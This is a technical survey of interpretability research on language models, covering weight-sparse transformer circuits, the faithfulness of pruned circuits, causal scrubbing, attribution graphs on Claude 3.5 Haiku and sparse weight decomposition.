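The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), these edges can do the task without the rest of the model, and deleting them makes the model fail.

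Gao and colleagues also tested their simplifying assumption that the query is constant. Across all kinds of training text, fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. One of the nodes also kept its meaning on this wider text. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, though the researchers say they picked this node as a good example.

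The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other text, so the account explains how the model closes strings but not everything these neurons and channels do.

### Many layers, few steps

Nine complete layers, or 18 sublayers, lie between the first MLP and the head in layer 10, which makes 2^18 = 262,144 possible paths. The circuit uses only the path that skips all 18. The first MLP writes the type of quotation mark to the residual stream, where it stays until the head reads it.

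A dense model has the same direct path, but all 18 sublayers in between can read the signal and add to it. In a sparse model, a sublayer can affect a channel only if it has a nonzero weight into that channel. This makes counting paths much easier, at least for the string circuit.

The string circuit is also a weak test of attribution through a long chain of causes, because the signal crosses ten layers but undergoes only two operations, one in the MLP and one in the attention head. The other two circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand are also short. They chose all three because they seemed simple, and each took about one person-day of work. A task that needed ten operations in a row would give errors more chances to build up, and might need many more nodes at each stage.

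### Counting brackets

The second task is to predict whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A flat list, such as `[1, 2`, needs one, and a list inside another list needs two.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into a value that marks opening brackets. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token and writes the average of these values to residual channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues call the nesting depth.

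A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query and compares the result with an attention sink, a fixed alternative that absorbs attention without passing anything on. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the average is high, the head raises the score for two closing brackets.

As described, the circuit measures how common opening brackets have been rather than how many are still open, which should cause two kinds of error. In an invented example, the head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above 0.07.

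| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input on the unpruned model. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a code comment made it close a flat list with two brackets, and lengthening a nested list made it predict only one closing bracket.

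This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because the researchers used the circuit to predict the full model's behavior on inputs they had not used to find the circuit. The failure on long lists isn't conclusive by itself, since one could have guessed that a small model would struggle with them. It is more convincing that the failure varied with the size of the signal in channel 1249, as the researchers' explanation implies. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, although the same mistake could have another cause.

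### What the circuits leave out

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 edges. They think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task to start from.

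They removed some of these parts by hand as redundant. Layer 3, for instance, writes nearly the same signal to channel 1249 as layer 2 does. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the loss on general text by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a scaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by only 0.0007. So they deleted layer 3 from the circuit and strengthened layer 2 to compensate.

This makes the algorithm easier to describe but changes the attribution. Layer 3 contributes to the answer in the real model, but the simplified circuit assigns its contribution to layer 2. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can also hide superposition, so they tested the replacement.

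The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The circuit's seven channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers describe the result as only partly interpretable.

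On more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in the size of their activations, so a complete account of these nodes has to explain why they have particular values as well as why they are active.

### Pruning can create a circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories, but measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, this held for only two of the three sparse models. The sparse models' advantage is therefore not just a result of counting edges.

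He then tested whether the circuits describe what the full model does. One task was to continue "when mia was at the park" with "she", or with "he" for a male name. Pruning found a circuit of about ten nodes for this task. When he changed the correct answers to the nonsensical "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, pruning still found a circuit, with only about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The model had never learned such a task, so the search must have assembled the behaviour from parts that serve other purposes.

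Circuits for sensible tasks have similar problems. When the full model predicts a pronoun, one head attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit lacks the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attends to every token equally. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. In other circuits, a node responds to different things before and after pruning. For example, one node separates questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full model.

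The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, and on those prompts the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. On the same prompts, many of these circuits predicted the opposite pronoun, giving the right one a probability close to zero.

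Part of the explanation is that pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling that also causes some self-repair magnifies the effect of the few surviving nodes. When Drori kept the full model's scaling, the circuits became much larger. They also handled the new prompts better in his bigger model but worse in a smaller one.

Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight he thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, though, the circuit for the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. He concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says his results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself.

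Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because disturbing activations should usually harm performance. This is reasonable for nodes chosen without regard to their effect, but pruning searches a very large number of combinations for one where the disturbances happen to help. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has better support than most because it predicted new failures of the full model. A circuit known only to be small and accurate could have the faults Drori found.

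### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the method, which tests an explanation by replacing activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The string circuit can illustrate the method's two conditions.

If two values of a node have the same meaning, they should be interchangeable. According to the explanation, the quote type classifier only distinguishes double from single quotation marks, so its activation on one double-quoted string should work equally well on any other. If the model gets worse after a swap, the activation carries something else that the model uses.

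Second, if a node is irrelevant, the circuit should still work when that node takes any value it has on ordinary text. Mean ablation tests only the average value, so a circuit can pass even if it works only when the rest of the network is held constant. Resample ablation restores the normal variation in the ablated nodes.

The sparse circuits don't fully meet either condition. Gao and colleagues tested the first by forcing each node in a circuit to take only two values, which often worked, but not for every task. They found the second much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, even without requiring the first.

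Activation patching is an easier test, but it would have missed part of one circuit. In one version of the variable task, the two prompts in each pair share the same name, which changes only between pairs. Patching swaps activations within a pair, which leaves the name unchanged, so it doesn't reveal the nodes that copy the name.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested a test intermediate between mean ablation and causal scrubbing. After a researcher selects a circuit, an opposing algorithm chooses which of the other nodes to ablate to do as much damage as possible. A circuit that depends on ablated nodes cancelling one another out would fail. The algorithm needs limits, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit.

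### One weight at a time

The string circuit's 32 unused edges raise the question of what a connection does outside the task researchers used to find it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to answer this for single weights across all kinds of text.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. From those passages, a language model generated up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a Python function. One rule was "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

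To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then removed it only where the rule applied. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If the loss rises by 1 unit when the weight stays active only where the rule applies, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If the loss rises by 9.5 units when the weight stays active only at the other positions, those positions recover 5%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.90. A rule had to score at least 0.75 to pass, and could not apply to more than half of all positions.

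The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, the rule also had to hold reliably across ten more samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The strictest test widened the gap between sparse and dense models. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed it. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models. Drori's two models provide the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text, but only 15.0% and 9.6% of their weights passed the test.

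The percentages also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Using a different one changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the four models stayed in the same order. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of weights are interpretable if those set to zero are included. Knowing that a connection is absent helps rule out causes, but about 85% of the working connections in OpenAI's model still lack a reliable rule.

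Some of these connections may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express. One weight in the string circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because the same token can appear inside or outside a string. A rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

In another example, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. The method gave each weight its own rule, with separate rules for numbers of one, two and three digits. A description of the whole neuron would have left out these distinctions. Even a rule that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes to the computation.

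### Cost and size

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and they can't skip a block just because it has zeros scattered through it. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Many neurons also stop working during training, which wastes more computation.

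Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce the compute needed, but say that models with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a challenge.

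Commenting on Gao's announcement of the research on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how to scale the method to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals behind a model's important decisions. According to the paper, even in the best case, complex behaviour in capable models would produce extremely large circuits. People might need other AI systems to interpret them.

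Researchers have trained models with more nonzero weights, but under a looser sparsity constraint. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) used eight-layer models with about 416 million weights and set between 25% and 90% of them to zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero weights in the sparsest model. The models learned only to choose the next step in short, synthetic logical proofs, so the results don't show that larger general models remain interpretable.

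Sheng and Fu compared circuits in dense models with those in models where 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than a random selection would. They seemed to share many attention heads, but much of that overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. It is therefore risky to assume that a circuit found in a sparse model also exists in a dense one, although the two models could still be running the same algorithm in different places.

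Their ablations gave clearer results. In a sparse model, removing the parts that appeared only in the circuits for multi-rule proofs lowered accuracy on those proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs.

### Limiting activity instead of weights

A network can also keep all its weights and allow only a few neurons to be active at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active for any token. To test how well people could describe its neurons, they had a language model describe each one and use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

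After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 MLP neurons left on, it still gives "eat" 95% of that probability. On 14 of 15 other prompts, the researchers found circuits that met the same standard with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

These numbers aren't comparable with the 12 nodes of the string circuit. Korznikov and colleagues counted only MLP neurons, so their totals leave out the attention heads that carry information between words. Each of their circuits covers one prompt, whereas each of Gao and colleagues' circuits has to handle a whole task. Korznikov and colleagues also chose the neurons for their effect on the answer and set the others to zero, so their search could in principle create circuits in the way Drori describes.

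Limiting activity also leaves the connections dense. Each neuron can still read every channel of the residual stream, including through weights that exist only because unrelated features share those channels. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that the main advantage of sparse weights is being sure that this interference is absent. He accepts the drawback of having to train a special model in return for cleaner circuits.

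### Bridges to a dense model

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model connected to it by bridges. Before each sublayer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's form, and another converts them back. The researchers train for accurate conversions. They also run hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and adjust the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids predict much the same tokens as the dense model.

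In one experiment, both models had four layers and the prompt contained a double-quoted string. The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and calculated how its value would change if the mark were single. They used the bridge to convert that change and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

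In a second experiment, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "while" or "if". Such lines have to end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", where a new line was correct, but the effect was weaker.

Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, because the sparse model could imitate the dense one and still work differently. The bridge experiments partly address this by intervening on the dense model itself, where a direction found through the sparse model has the expected effect on the output. But the dense model may still compute the type of quotation mark through different steps, and training on hybrids already encourages the converted activations to work in the dense model. To test the steps, researchers could ablate the parts of the dense model that correspond to each node in the sparse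 circuit and check whether the effects match.

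## Tracing ordinary networks after training

Gao and colleagues' bridges connect a dense model to a sparse one that imitates all its layers. Another way to trace a dense model is to imitate only its MLPs and keep its own attention heads. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used this approach to follow a commercial model's computation from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024.

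### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder is a network trained to compute an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, and training penalises it for activating many of them at once. As a result, each unit, called a feature, often responds to something narrower than a neuron does, such as a single word or topic.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

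a_k = J(E_k x_k)

ŷ_m = Σ D_k→m a_k, summed over every layer k up to m

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, E_k holds the weights that read it, and J sets values below a threshold to zero. The resulting list of feature activations at layer k is a_k. D_k→m holds the weights with which those features write to layer m, and ŷ_m is the estimate of layer m's MLP output.

Letting features write to later layers makes the chains shorter. For the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the shorter one omits. If the original model works that way too, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

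The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate for ordinary text could differ.

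### Freezing the rest

To explain the model's answer to one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the replacement model to fit that prompt. They correct each MLP estimate by adding an error term equal to the actual output minus the estimate. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the divisors it uses to rescale the residual stream. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output. The error terms guarantee this match by definition, as the residual does in Steerling-8B, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

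After this, the only non-linear steps left are the features' thresholds. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

effect = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of the connection. For example, an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.8 add 1.6 to the input of t. The connection strength includes every route from s to t through attention heads and skip connections. The software computes the sum by working backwards through the frozen network, so nobody has to test the routes one at a time. The effects on t, including those of error terms, add up exactly to its total input, and a feature's share doesn't depend on the order in which one restores the others.

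Freezing achieves this by removing an interaction. A head multiplies the information it takes from a token by how much it attends to that token. The toy network used to explain Shapley values had a similar product, y = m × x2. Holding m at 1 makes y equal x2, so x2 gets all the credit. Similarly, a graph with frozen attention credits the information a head carried but not whatever made the head attend to that token.

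Freezing also limits the result to one prompt. A different prompt has different attention patterns, divisors and error terms, so w_st can change even if the same two features are active. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a single point.

The researchers also looked for connections that hold across prompts. The part of w_st that runs only through skip connections is the same for every prompt, but many of these fixed connections join features that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant proportion of even the strongest positive connections. Features can also be too specific to generalise. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve.

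### From Dallas to Austin

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They ignore the signs of the effects, scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a table A. The influence of one node on another through paths of every length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. Because the signs are gone, a path that raises the answer's score can't cancel one that lowers it, and both can survive the pruning. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

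Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku works out the state and then its capital, although it also uses a shortcut.

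The researchers tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

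They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce California's capital. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before running the tests, which made it harder to adapt the explanation to the results. Some swaps with places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

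The account covers several successive steps between the prompt and the answer, so it goes further than Steerling-8B's concept layer. But it doesn't explain why the attention heads took information from particular tokens.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present successful cases and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

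Error terms are one reason for the failures. They have no inputs in the graph, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and 39% started at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

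The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it invents a fact may require finding out what switched those features off. The researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they first have to guess which of millions to add.

Labels are another source of error. To study how Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues checked features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had mislabelled some features when relying only on text examples. One feature that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. For topics such as harmful requests, nobody can list every case.

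The intervention results also need careful interpretation. If feature A writes directly to feature B and attention is frozen, changing A will almost inevitably change B as predicted, so effects further along the chain are a better test. The researchers also tended to choose the layer where an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little.

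In broader tests across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and compared its predicted influence on later features with the actual effect. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct effects that were almost bound to match.

In another test, they made the same change to the original model and the frozen replacement. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. Agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Transcoders with more features reproduced the model's output more often but did slightly worse on this test. The graphs can therefore predict the effects of a change reasonably well over a few layers, but not over many. The Dallas test is less demanding, because it changes whole groups of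 features and checks only roughly what happens next.

### Explaining where attention goes

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, Haiku answered "B" because of the letter B in the prompt. The graph didn't show how Haiku had chosen that option over the others.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover such cases. A head's attention score for a token, before the softmax, is a product of the current position's query and the token's key. If features describe the residual stream at both positions, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors:

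score = Σ a_i × b_j × w_ij

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current position, b_j is the activation of feature j at the other token, and w_ij is the head's weight for that pair of features. With 200 active features at each position, each pair of tokens has 40,000 feature pairs, so the researchers rank them by size.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each effect. Kamath and colleagues describe the residual stream with a new set of features at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers, because so many routes join distant features. This identifies the heads, but effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the method loses the exact attribution that transcoders provide there.

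In the question about the war, the relevant heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens for 1945. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to option A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They couldn't fully explain how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

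The researchers also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found no clear evidence that it recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the colour in the question, which is what they had expected. One set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two go together, and another set attended from "red" to "banana" because they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The features on "banana" were much the same for both colours, so a graph that didn't identify the heads would not have shown the difference.

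In a third example, Haiku had to repeat the name "Sally" after the word "Aunt". The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads to change the answer, which they attribute to self-repair. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

The method explains a token's attention score but not how its share of attention depends on the other tokens' scores. If one token scores 5 and nine others score 0, the first gets 94% of the attention. If two of the others also score 5, it gets 33%, although its score and the explanation of that score haven't changed. Researchers have to look for other high-scoring tokens by hand.

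Other researchers are working on the same problem. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the small sets of signals that cause an attention head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores among features and calculates how much of each score remains unexplained.

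### Decomposing the weights

Transcoders imitate a network's activations, so they may arrive at the same values through a different computation than the network uses. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into simpler components. For example, if a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, one component could hold the 3 and another the 5. Together they reproduce the layer, but an input of (1, 0) needs only the first component.

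According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) has the same three aims: the components should reproduce the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each component should be simple. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) is a more scalable version, and VPD (2026) extends the approach to language models. But when Yan and colleagues applied the original VPD to a single matrix in GPT-2 small, it couldn't match the other methods' accuracy. They used a modified version to compare circuits.

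Their own method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Yan and colleagues choose A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit with three inputs and two outputs has five connections. In an exact decomposition with dense matrices, by contrast, a unit can connect to every input and output. Yan and colleagues can then score the units, keep the most important ones and mean-ablate the rest.

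Yan and colleagues tested the method on one matrix at a time in GPT-2 small, in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights and in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion. Compared with transcoders that predicted text equally well, the method used less than 1% of the data and found circuits with fewer connections. Counting connections favours a method that limits them by design. They also report that their circuits needed fewer units, which is a fairer comparison. Neither result tests attribution through many layers, because each circuit lies within one matrix.

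They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small. The errors added up, and the model's loss was 3.90. Training the remaining nonzero values to predict text lowered the loss to 3.44. This training rewarded good predictions, not agreement with GPT-2, so the retrained model may no longer work the way GPT-2 does. It is closer to a new sparse model that started from GPT-2's weights.

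The units also don't have a unique meaning. Yan and colleagues say a different sample of text or a different limit on connections can produce different units. They inspected six highly ranked units from a circuit for comparing numbers, chosen from 9,208 candidates. Four appeared to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

### Tracing afterwards or designing in advance

Yan and colleagues also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch, following Gao and colleagues' approach. It had the same number of nonzero weights as the decomposed GPT-2 small, about 26.8 million, and almost the same loss (3.45). The two models needed similar numbers of connections on two tasks, comparing numbers and choosing pronouns. On the Mary and John task and a code-documentation task, removing the circuit worsened the decomposed model's score but barely changed or slightly improved the sparse model's.

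This favours starting from an ordinary model, but it doesn't test very sparse designs. About 68% of the sparse model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The sparse model may also never have learned the two tasks on which its circuits failed, in which case removing a circuit would have little effect. It trained on 2.9 billion tokens, whereas Yan and colleagues needed 20.6 million to decompose and retrain GPT-2 small, not counting GPT-2's original training.

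Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, which favours designing networks to be explainable over tracing ordinary ones after training. They also argue that circuits made of learned features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. A connection in a sparse model is an actual weight, whereas a "Texas" feature belongs to a transcoder that only approximates Haiku. Basu and colleagues' triage study can't show which approach is better, because its two models were too different.

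| Approach | Depth of the account | Intervention results | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | Several steps from prompt to answer, with attention frozen | Swapping "Texas" for "California" changed the answer as predicted, but detailed predictions failed over many layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Circuits in all 12 blocks, after retraining | Removing circuits hurt performance on all four tasks | GPT-2 small in full, one matrix of a 27-billion-weight model |
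| Weight-sparse transformers | Two operations across ten layers | A circuit predicted new errors in the full model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Concept layer | The last step only | Exact for one token's score, no better than random when steering triage | Steerling-8B |
| Interchange training on BERT | One internal variable between two unexplained stretches | Nearly all swaps gave the predicted answer | 12-layer BERT |

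Compute requirements explain some of the difference in model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Anyone can then reuse the trained transcoder on new prompts, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library for building the graphs. With weight-sparse training, the model itself instead needs far more compute.

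The two comparisons of sparse and dense models measure the size of circuits for short tasks, so they don't show which approach would let researchers trace a longer chain of causes. A better test would teach a sparse model and a dense one the same invented facts about cities, regions and capitals. Researchers could trace both models' answers to questions like the one about Dallas, then swap the region and check whether each trace predicts the changes in every later layer.
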